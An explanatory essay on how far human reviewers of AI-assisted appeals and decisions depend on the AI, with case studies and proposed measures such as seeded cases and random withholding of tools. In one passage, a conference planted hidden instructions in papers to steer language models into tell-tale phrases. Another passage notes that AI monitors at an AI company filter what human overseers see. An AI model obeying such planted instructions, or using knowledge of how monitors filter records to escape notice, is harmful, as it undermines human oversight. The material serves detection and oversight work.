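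Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI in initial decisions, not appeals. Since January 2026, private companies have used AI to help screen requests for certain treatments in six states under the traditional government-run programme. The AI may flag a request, but a qualified clinician has to agree before the company rejects it. A doctor whose request is rejected can resubmit it with more evidence, which makes the second attempt a kind of review.

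The companies receive a share of Medicare's savings, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. An outside review organisation cannot be paid more for siding with the insurer. The human reviewer in WISeR therefore has less organisational independence than Ellen's external reviewer, though both may work from an AI summary. If the patient has the treatment anyway and Medicare refuses to pay, the ordinary Medicare appeals process applies.

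### What Uber had to show

Nevada and the review organisations are open about using AI. In the Netherlands, drivers had to go to court to find out what Uber's human reviewers had done. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. The drivers argued that the decisions were solely automated, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

Uber said that a specialised team investigated every flag and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as evidence of meaningful human intervention, as De Clercq explains in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

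In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found a description of the procedure insufficient and ruled for three of the four drivers on this point. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced those three decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated by hand, but didn't show that this was much more than a symbolic act. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had contacted after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent.

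The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which he didn't dispute. The court found that this made human involvement plausible enough. That was a fairly low standard, since an employee can interview someone and still do what the software recommends. But both sides can confirm that an interview took place, and they may not be able to do so when two employees in Kraków click "agree".

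The most important point for other appeals is that Uber had to produce the evidence. The drivers could hardly know what had happened inside Uber's risk team. Once they had challenged the decisions, the court expected Uber to explain the human role in them, and Uber lost where it couldn't. The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about the automated decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that, in a further ruling that October, a court imposed €584,000 in penalties on Uber because it hadn't complied properly.

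A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions between 2018 and 2022. This separate case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and when it blocked or permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

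Uber disputes this. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that it had never automated permanent removals and that its policies include human reviews and a way for drivers to challenge suspensions. It also argued that few people were affected, saying that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that Uber has appealed and that the regulator considers the conduct to have stopped.

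The fine concerns decisions that the regulator found no human had looked at. The 2023 ruling is the more useful precedent for a superficial human review, because Uber had reviewers and a written procedure in that case. Neither case involved a reviewer who consulted a second AI tool.

### Chinook and the demand for clear evidence

Canadian applicants have had a much harder time. Chinook software gathers information from immigration files into a spreadsheet so that officers can process applications faster. The government denies that it is AI, and the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* describes it as a support tool that neither makes nor recommends decisions. Applicants who are refused a visa or work permit can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, and several have argued that the software, rather than an officer,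 made it.

In Haghshenas, an early case, the judge accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence" (quoted by BC Injury Law). This made no difference, because the evidence was that an officer had made the decision, and the court had to assess whether that decision was reasonable.

Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes two later attempts. In Espinosa Cotacachi (2024), a woman who had been refused a work permit pointed out that the officer had decided very quickly and given her relatives almost the same reasons. The court replied that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. It found that her theory about the software was speculation, not "clear evidence". In Pjetracaj (2025), there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook, and the judge repeated that an applicant would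 need clear evidence that its use had made the decision unfair or unreasonable.

Applicants may have trouble getting that evidence. In Mehrara (2024), the applicants wanted the court record to include the officer's working notes from Chinook, the risk indicators and the underlying spreadsheet. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the judge found none of these relevant to the review they had requested. The notes showed the officer's thinking, but the court reviews the reasons the officer gave. CILA, a Canadian immigration lawyers' association, adds that applicants can still ask the court to order the release of missing records, and that courts presume officers considered all the evidence unless something suggests otherwise. Applicants therefore need evidence to overcome the presumption, but the records most likely to contain it may be left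 out of the court record.

The Canadian position has a reasonable defence. If every use of software entitled applicants to an officer's private notes, the court would spend its time on how officers think rather than on whether their decisions make sense. An applicant whose evidence the officer ignored can also win without proving anything about Chinook. Law360 Canada takes Mehrara as a sign that the court demands meaningful engagement with the evidence. Under this approach, Ellen could simply show that the refusal never mentioned her eight weeks of treatment.

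The defence works less well when AI writes the reasons. A language model can mention every document in the file and appear to weigh each one, whether or not the officer did. A court that looks only at the finished reasons might find meaningful engagement where there was none. Uber's drivers won because their court asked what the humans had done, while the Canadian court mostly asks whether the result was justified. Asking what the humans did is far more useful to someone who believes that nobody read their file.

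### YouTube's rapid refusals

YouTube creators can appeal the removal of a video or channel. In the autumn of 2025, several complained that YouTube had refused their appeals within minutes, which they thought was too fast for a person to have watched the videos. Some had published tutorials on installing Windows 11 without a Microsoft account or on unsupported computers. YouTube restored videos that the technology site Ars Technica had asked about, but denied that a problem with automation had caused the removals or the refused appeals.

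That reply leaves unclear how much of the work automation did when it was functioning as intended. A creator can prove when they submitted the appeal and when they received the refusal, but only YouTube has records of who opened the case, what they watched and whether a model suggested the decision.

The timestamps are decent evidence that nobody watched a long video from start to finish, but weaker evidence that no human was involved, because a moderator might look at the title, the transcript and the passage flagged in the first decision. The restored videos show that ordinary appeals had failed to correct decisions that YouTube reversed once journalists got involved, but they don't show that AI caused the mistakes.

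### Court orders withdrawn over AI errors

Two American federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers found serious mistakes in them. Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey shareholder lawsuit misquoted earlier cases and misstated their outcomes. Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law on diversity programmes named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law.

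Neither judge explained what had happened until October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether AI was involved. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to help with a draft. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

Neither judge was reviewing an AI decision, but the incidents show that the person who signs an order can be unaware that AI was used to prepare it. The errors were discovered because both sides had lawyers who knew the case and read the order closely. They were also easy to prove, since anyone can look up a quotation. If the tool had quoted every precedent correctly but left out the most important one, the lawyers might have disagreed with the order without suspecting that AI was involved. Someone appealing a benefit refusal without a lawyer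 would be less likely to notice even an invented precedent.

AI mistakes can also reach a judge through the parties, even if the judge never uses AI. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, and the judge had signed it.

Some judges voluntarily disclose that they used AI. In a British tax case, VP Evans (2025), tribunal judge Christopher McNall said he had used AI to summarise documents and had checked the summaries, but had not used it for legal research. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, quoted ChatGPT's answers in an appeal about whether an insurer should charge an autistic child's family for treatment. Colombia's Constitutional Court later found no breach of due process, largely because the judge had reached his decision before consulting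 the chatbot. The court treated something close to informational independence as a reason to let the ruling stand.

Such disclosure isn't the norm. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales says they generally don't have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and it treats AI as a possible secondary tool. An appellant there could lose an appeal decided on the basis of an AI summary and have no way of knowing that AI was used.

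### How many reviewers use AI

Researchers at Northwestern University contacted a random sample of 502 American federal judges and published the results in 2026. Of these judges, 112 (22%) responded. More than 60% of the respondents said they used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, and about 22% of respondents said they used one weekly or daily.

Because the response rate was low, the true share in the sample could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of the judges who didn't answer used AI, to about 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may well have been more willing to answer. The 60% also covers very different tools, and a judge who lets a legal database find cases delegates less to AI than one who asks a chatbot how to rule.

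An earlier UNESCO survey, published in 2024, received 563 responses from judges, prosecutors, lawyers and others in 96 countries. It found that 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had given them guidelines or training. The respondents don't represent any particular court system, so the gap between use and guidance is more informative than the 44%.

The figures for caseworkers are less specific. Britain's Alan Turing Institute surveyed 938 people working in education, health, social work and the emergency services, and reported in 2024 that 22% actively used generative AI. Few of these people decide appeals. Tribunal members who use AI are even harder to count. In *AI on trial*, Green (2026) found 388 Canadian legal decisions between early 2021 and mid-2025 that mention AI, but some decisions may mention it because a party complained about it,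 and the count misses judges who used AI without saying so.

There seems to be no comparable survey of the doctors who review refusals for insurers or outside review organisations. The 84% figure for insurers using AI counts companies, some of which may use it only for routine approvals. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,000 practising doctors in December 2024 and found that 61% worried that insurers' AI was increasing refusals. These doctors send requests to insurers, so the survey measured their worries rather than what reviewers do.

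Nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision, according to research by the Dutch data protection authority that PPC Land describes. People unaware of this right are unlikely to ask what software a reviewer uses.

The best evidence on undisclosed use comes from academic peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. Unlike in an appeal, usually no AI has judged the paper first, but the reviewer similarly has to assess a long document in little time. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers of about 1,600 academics in 111 countries, just over half said they had used AI while reviewing. Of those, 59% had used it to help write their reports, and 29% to summarise the paper or check for gaps and references.

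Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, checked about 76,000 peer reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, and classed 21% as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and their results don't show whether a reviewer formed an opinion and asked a model to write it up, or never read the paper.

Another machine learning conference, ICML, detected reviewers' use of AI more directly. It assigned part of its 2026 reviewing to people who had agreed not to use language models and knew they could be punished if they did. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that a person would not normally see but that would lead a model to put particular phrases in its review. They found the phrases in nearly 800 reviews by about 500 people, and rejected almost 500 papers connected with those reviewers. The true number of violations was probably higher, since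 anyone who rewrote the model's text or pasted in only part of the paper could have escaped detection. Violations of a ban like Colorado's would also be hard to detect, and most organisations that handle appeals don't secretly test their staff for AI use.

Peer review also offers a rare estimate of whether AI use changes results. *The AI Review Lottery*, a 2024 study of an earlier ICLR conference, estimated that AI had helped write at least 15.8% of the reviews. Among papers close to the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The researchers could compare them because ICLR publishes its reviews and several people review each paper. Ellen's appeal has one reviewer at each stage, and her insurer publishes nothing about how that person decided.

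## How a reviewer's independence could be measured

Ellen's insurer could measure how much its reviewers depend on AI, because it controls what they see and can give them cases whose right answers it already knows. There are at least six ways to do this. The weakest use records that the insurer's software may already keep, and the strongest takes the AI tool away from reviewers at random.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar range of tests for the oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. In the least demanding, an auditor works through a checklist, checking, for example, whether anyone has told the overseers that people tend to trust AI too much. In the most demanding, researchers observe whether overseers notice wrong outputs and correct them. Such studies need people who know how to run experiments,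 the results may not apply elsewhere, and the organisation may have to repeat them when the system or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a study if the result is unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Ellen's reviewer could pass every item, as a trained doctor with full authority to reverse the refusal, without opening page 212.

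Ghanem goes further and pairs each condition for effective human review with an indicator that shows whether an organisation meets it.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded errors the reviewer catches without AI |
| Time | Typical review time against the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields |
| Judgement before the AI's verdict | Share of decisions with an earlier recorded view; how often it differs from the AI's |
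| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded errors over time; override rate against the machine's measured error rate |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt the system | Time taken to halt it in drills |

Ghanem wrote this for software security, and the last row matters less to someone appealing a single refusal. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so nobody has yet shown that organisations that score well on these indicators catch more errors. Some of the indicators are also much stronger evidence than others.

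### Process records and override rates

An appeals body can log how long a reviewer spent on a case, which documents they opened, and which AI tools and versions they used. These records are better for identifying bad reviews than for confirming that a review was good. If the log shows that nobody opened page 212, the reviewer can't have found Ellen's physiotherapy letter there. If someone did open it, they may still have scrolled past the letter. Staff who know that managers count opened documents will also probably open more of them.

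There is some evidence that a reviewer who checks more sources catches more errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts for a single wrong figure and could look up lines in company accounts. With one lookup it caught about a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. The paper cautions that this is not direct evidence about people. The AI reviewer never missed an error on a line it had looked up, but a tired doctor reading a long file might.

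A log of AI tools covers only the software the employer provides, so it misses a chatbot on the reviewer's own phone. It is still worth keeping because it records each tool's version number. Without that number, nobody can tell later whether a second opinion came from the same model that made the refusal, or whether a change in results followed a software update.

Override rates are more informative once someone has measured the AI's error rate by rechecking a random sample of its outputs, because good and bad reviewers can have the same override rate. Ghanem argues that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is fair over thousands of cases but too harsh over a few dozen, because someone who checks 50 outputs from a system that errs 1% of the time has a 61% chance of encountering no errors.

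Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer appears to supervise an AI but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Their indicators of it include review times and override rates, but they warn that a high share of unchanged approvals could mean either that the model is good or that the review is a formality.

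The equivalent figure in an appeal is how often the reviewer departs from the tool's recommendations. Like the override rate, it doesn't show whether the reviewer departed from the right recommendations.

### A view recorded before the AI's answer

The appeals body could ask reviewers to read the file and record a provisional decision before they see the AI's answer. The software would have to lock that first entry. The appeals body could then count how often the reviewer's provisional decision differed from the AI's answer, and how often the reviewer changed that decision afterwards.

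Suppose a reviewer's first answer differs from the tool's answer in 20 of 100 appeals, and the reviewer then switches to the tool's answer in 15 of the 20. This shows that the tool has a lot of influence, which neither review times nor override rates could show. It doesn't show whether the influence is good, because the reviewer could have been correcting mistakes or abandoning correct answers. Doctors did both in the experiments where they answered first.

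The measure also depends on reviewers taking their first answer seriously. A reviewer who knows that the AI's answer will soon appear may just guess. Guesses differ from the AI's answer more often than considered judgements do, so a careless reviewer could seem more independent at the first stage and more easily swayed at the second. And if the reviewer has already read an AI summary of the file, their first answer is not independent of AI, even if the software shows that they entered it before seeing the AI's answer.

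Some laboratories already work in roughly this way. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center checks some of its firearms work. A second examiner studies the same bullets and casings without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusions. A manager records both conclusions before the examiners discuss any difference, so the record keeps both original opinions even if one examiner later persuades the other.

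### Errors the reviewer shares with the model

A reviewer may agree with the model more often than chance would predict because the reviewer depends on it or because both are accurate. On live appeals, where nobody knows the right answers, a chance-adjusted measure of agreement such as kappa can't distinguish between these explanations.

A reviewer's independence from the tool can be measured on cases with known answers. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the tool is wrong on 15 and the reviewer on 20. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 3. If both are wrong on 11, their errors overlap more than chance would explain. Comparing their reasons also helps. A reviewer and a tool that both wrote "no physiotherapy documented" probably made the same mistake, while a reviewer who misread the six-week rule made a different one.

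Ghanem proposes a *coincident-failure ratio* for this purpose. It needs two sets of wrong decisions, one that the AI system made itself and one that someone prepared independently of it. The ratio is

share of the system's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of the other errors that the reviewer misses

A reviewer who misses 45% of the system's errors and 30% of other errors has a ratio of 1.5, the first rate divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer finds the system's errors as often as other errors. Ghanem also predicts that reviewers who see the machine's verdict before recording a judgement will have a higher ratio than those who see it afterwards. Testing this would require little more than showing half of the reviewers the verdict before they record a judgement.

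The ratio can mislead in both directions. If the independently prepared errors are easier to find, every reviewer will score above 1, even one who has never seen the system's output. A reviewer who upholds every refusal misses all the errors in both sets and scores exactly 1. That reviewer counts as perfectly independent but is useless to Ellen, so the ratio means little without the catch rate.

Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error, with a margin of uncertainty, and recalculating it whenever either side changes its model or supplier. A reviewer might make arithmetic errors independently of the system but share many of its errors about what "medically necessary" means. Regulators rarely ask for anything like this. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on how public bodies should check AI and found that they call for testing and human oversight but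 don't consistently cover shared errors.

### Seeded cases and the airport precedent

A *seeded case* is a test case with a known right answer that someone places among real cases to see whether the reviewer finds the error. Seeded cases measure the catch rate directly, while the earlier measures give only indirect evidence of it. They also take more work, because someone has to build them, disguise them and make sure the answers are right.

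Airports have the longest record of doing this. With *threat image projection*, software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the security officer sees something suspicious and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it inserted the item. As early as 2000, Monichetti and Snyder were planning for the US aviation agency how to compare officers' performance on fictional and real threats (*Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*).

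In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years, to find out how many images an officer had to see before the score was reliable. About 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between officers' scores came from real differences between them and the rest from chance. That is adequate for comparing groups. Textbooks recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took 214 images on average.

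These numbers make it hard to grade individual reviewers. A reviewer who decides 1,000 appeals a year, 3% of them seeded, would see 30 test cases and need more than three years to reach 100. By then, the insurer would probably have replaced the tool. But a team of 20 such reviewers would complete 600 test cases in a year, which is plenty to measure the team as a whole.

Buser and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted how well officers found real prohibited items. The airport had sent people through security with such items in 1,184 covert tests, and officers found 79% of the items. An officer whose score on the inserted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. But officers did better on the inserted images than on the real items. A team that catches 80% of seeded errors will therefore not necessarily catch 80% of real ones,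 but a drop to 60% of seeded errors after the insurer introduces a new tool is a reason to worry.

The airport's system recorded only hits and misses, so it couldn't show how often officers stopped harmless bags. As the average hit rate approached 90%, the scores also stopped distinguishing good officers from very good ones. The rate may have risen because the officers improved or because they had seen the same images too often.

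The kinds of error used in the test also matter. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best found 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If people have the same weakness, a test made up mostly of altered numbers would overstate how well reviewers find what an AI summary has left out. Ellen lost her operation because of that kind of error.

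Seeded cases measure statistical independence best when they use real errors made by the system whose decisions the reviewer checks. A colleague might invent errors that the system would never make.

### Taking the tool away at random

A low catch rate on seeded cases doesn't show whether the tool caused the misses, because the reviewers might miss just as many without it. Comparing results from before and after the tool's introduction doesn't show this either, because the staff, the caseload and the first system may also have changed.

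With *random withholding*, a computer decides at random for each case whether the reviewer can use the tool. The two groups of cases otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the tool. None of the other measures isolates the tool's effect in this way. The default-judgment experiment in Los Angeles used a similar method with law students and old court files, and researchers in Wisconsin randomised whether judges saw a risk recommendation in live bail cases.

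Withholding the AI tool from some cases is useful even in live appeals where nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the insurer whose overturn rate fell from 28% to 9% had randomly chosen which cases got the tool. It couldn't then attribute a lower rate in the cases with the tool to better first decisions, because those would be equally good in both groups. It still wouldn't know which group's rate was closer to correct. To find that out, it would need seeded cases, whose right answers are known. Combining withholding with seeded cases gives the strongest test available.

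The comparison shows how reviewers work after losing a tool they are used to, which may differ from how they would work if they had never had it. Reviewers could also get around the restriction by opening a chatbot of their own. And the insurer has to decide what to withhold. If both groups read the same AI summary and the insurer withholds only the recommendation from one of them, the test can't measure the summary's influence.

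### A worked example

Suppose an insurer collects 200 closed cases in which its AI system wrongly refused a claim and an outside reviewer later reversed the refusal on evidence already in the file. The insurer changes the names and dates and mixes the cases into its own reviewers' ordinary work. It randomly picks 100 of the cases for them to review with their AI tool and has them review the other 100 without it. The reviewers catch 44 of the wrong refusals with the tool and 68 without it.

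The difference is 24 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, and the usual formula for its standard error is

√(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 100) = 0.068

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 37 points. The tool almost certainly lowers the catch rate, but the test is too imprecise to distinguish a drop of about 10 points from one of about 33.

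So far, a reviewer could get a perfect score by reversing every refusal. The insurer therefore adds 200 correct refusals from closed cases, again making the tool available for a random half.

| | With the tool | Without the tool | Reverses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals caught | 44 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 5 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
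| Catch rate minus wrongful reversal rate | 39 points | 56 points | 0 points |

On the combined score, a reviewer who reverses every decision gets zero, and so does one who upholds every decision. Reviewers score 17 points higher without the tool, with an interval of about 2 to 32. The tool seems to reduce wrongful reversals by 7 points, but the interval runs from about 15 fewer to 1 more, so the difference could be due to chance.

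Testing reviewers on correct decisions can also reveal problems that a test made up only of wrong ones would miss. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check other models' work, with more or less detailed accounts of the steps behind it. The overseers caught nearly all the errors at every level of detail, but some rejected more of the correct work when the accounts were more detailed.

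As in the earlier model, whether the tool helps depends on the share of appealed refusals that are wrong. Here it reduces total errors if that share is below about 23%. If the insurer counts upholding a wrong refusal as three times as bad as reversing a correct one, the tool helps only if the share is below about 9%.

The insurer can also learn why the tool lowered the catch rate by running the tool on all 200 wrong refusals and hiding the results from the reviewers who work without it. Suppose the tool repeats the original error in 70 of the 100 cases in each group.

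| | Caught with the tool | Caught without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool repeated the error | 17 of 70 (24%) | 46 of 70 (66%) |
| Tool gave the right answer | 27 of 30 (90%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| All wrong refusals | 44 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

The tool helps when it is right but does a lot of harm when it repeats the system's error, as it usually does. Putting these numbers into the earlier catch-rate formula, with h at 0.68 and s at 0.7, gives an L of about 0.63, which means reviewers followed the tool in about 63% of cases. Replacing the tool could therefore be an alternative to removing it. A replacement that repeated only 20% of the system's errors would raise the catch rate to about 76%, if reviewers followed it just as often.

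The intervals assume that cases are independent, which is reasonable if the insurer randomly assigns the tool case by case. If it gave the tool to half of its reviewers for the whole test, one unusually careless reviewer could distort a group's result. With ten cases per reviewer and a modest correlation (0.1) between results from the same reviewer, the interval for the catch rate would widen to about 6 to 42 points. Detecting smaller effects would also take far more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, the insurer would need nearly 400 wrong refusals in each group.

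### Auditing a sample of decisions

Seeded cases test reviewers on errors the organisation already knows about. Someone has to recheck real decisions to find other errors, and no organisation has the resources to recheck them all.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which decisions to audit. The AI system attaches a confidence score to each decision. An auditor checks every decision that scores below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. The organisation sets a target for the share of the AI's errors that go unaudited, and the method adjusts the threshold to keep the actual share close to that target.

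Suppose the target is 10% and the auditor spot-checks 5% of the high-confidence decisions. An error found in a spot check stands for about 20 others like it, most of them unseen, so it raises the threshold sharply and the auditor checks more decisions afterwards. The auditor already checks every decision below the threshold, so an error there lowers the threshold slightly. With these settings, one spot-check error moves the threshold 170 times as far as one error below it.

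Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that go unaudited will differ from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ n

where γ is the spot-check rate, η controls how far the threshold moves each time, and n is the expected number of errors the AI has made. The proof needs no assumptions about where the errors come from or how good the confidence scores are, though poor scores mean more auditing. That is a real advantage, because such scores can be erratic. In Yorke's experiment, the same cut-off sent anywhere from 0.9% to 41% of answers to a human, depending on how Yorke had set up the model.

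The guarantee takes a long time to become useful when errors are rare. With γ at 0.05 and η at 0.01, the share is guaranteed to be within 10 percentage points of the target after 1,200 errors, and within one point only after 12,000. A large insurer could reach that many errors early on, but a small tribunal never would. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a variant for rare errors.

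They also assume that the auditor is always right, which is in doubt here. If the auditor checks 90% of the AI's errors but catches only 70% of those, 37% of all the errors survive, rather than 10%. Seeded cases can be used to estimate the auditor's catch rate, so the two methods work best together.

The random spot checks are the part most worth copying. Without them, the AI's output determines what its human checkers see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic, where AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week and people read about 50 of them, after automated filtering and summarising. Those 50 may well be the most alarming, but reading them can't reveal what the monitors failed to flag. An appeals body that rechecks only the cases its software marks as doubtful would likewise miss cases like Ellen's,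 which the software treated as entirely routine.

The EDPS, which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* that they sample decision logs, for instance 10% of them, and include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It also recommends recording every override, periodically testing staff without the system's support, and regularly injecting anomalies where this won't harm anyone. These measures cover most of the worked example, except for random assignment. However, the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and an institution can tick the box for testing staff without AI but never compare their results with how they perform when they have it.

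### Objections

Many appeals have no agreed right answer, and Langer and colleagues note that some legal aims, such as fairness, have several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. The best solution is to use closed cases that a higher body, such as a tribunal or an outside reviewer, has settled. The organisation should leave out cases decided on new evidence, because the first reviewer couldn't have known about it. It should also prefer rulings that the higher body made without AI, and unpublished rulings, since published ones may be in a model's training data.

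This reply is limited because cases that reach a higher body are unusual, and the clearest ones tend to involve plain mistakes of fact. A team could do well on them and still defer to the tool on every question of judgement. For those questions, withholding the tool at random can at least show whether it changes the outcome, and a panel could then read the cases where it seems to.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, as airport officers clearly can to some extent. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 51 officers rated 600 inserted images, and that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags, so the quality of a fake depends heavily on what surrounds it.

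The Houston laboratory disguised its tests much more successfully. Its quality staff gave each test case an invented suspect, a real street address and a number from the police records system, then sent it through the police property room like any other evidence. Analysts spotted 51 of the 973 test cases submitted between 2015 and 2018. An appeals file should be easier to fake than a blood sample, because the organisation can reuse a real file and change only the identifying details. Ghanem advises keeping test sets secret and rotating them. According to *Covert Testing*, an archived US government page, airport testers design harder tests once officers consistently discover the old ones.

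Disguising tests is worth the effort because people may behave differently when they know they are being tested, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study of American forensic laboratories in which errors were more common on disguised samples than on declared ones. Who runs the tests also matters. Houston's quality division reports to senior management, not to the laboratory sections it tests. The US airport security agency found in 2015 that results from one of its own covert testing programmes had probably been too favourable, and it hired a contractor to run independent tests, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016).

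Targets for disagreement are a more serious danger, in my view of the incentives any manager would face, than clever reviewers are.

If an insurer rewards reviewers for overruling the tool, they will overrule it even when it is right. The EDPS lists override frequency among the possible performance indicators for oversight. It is fine for monitoring but would make a poor target. Buser and colleagues report that some airports already reward or penalise officers for their hit rates on inserted images. An officer can raise that rate by pressing the button more often. Reviewers should be scored on their catch rate and wrongful reversal rate together, and should never be given a quota for disagreement.

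Finally, testing must not delay real appellants. At 20 minutes each, the 400 cases in the worked example would take about 133 hours, or three to four weeks of one reviewer's time. In a team of 20, each reviewer would spend less than seven hours on them, which an insurer could schedule for quiet periods. The test cases are already closed, so nobody is waiting for an answer, and the quality staff can intercept the letter before it goes out.

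Withholding the tool from live appeals is harder to justify, since some people may get a slower or worse review. But until someone runs the test, nobody knows which group is worse off. The insurer could exempt urgent appeals before the random draw and let a reviewer have the tool back if a deadline approaches. In the analysis, it should count those reassigned cases in the group they were originally drawn into. Otherwise difficult cases would move into the group with the tool and make the tool look worse than it is.

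### The records an appeals body would need

To use all six measures, an appeals body would have to keep the following for each case:

- the first system's version and its output;
- every AI tool the reviewer used, with its version and what it displayed, or a statement that the reviewer used none;
- the documents the reviewer opened, and when;
- the reviewer's provisional decision, locked before the AI's recommendation appeared;
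- the final decision, the reasons for it and any evidence that arrived after the refusal;
- whether the random draw made the tool available;
- the right answer, if a seeded case or a later ruling supplies one.

Software can fill in most of this. The ICO's *Human review* guidance already tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, which covers part of the fifth item. Colorado's August draft leaves out the tools used and the documents opened. A separate quality team should hold the list of seeded cases and their answers until the reviewer has decided, because a reviewer who can see the list knows which cases are tests.
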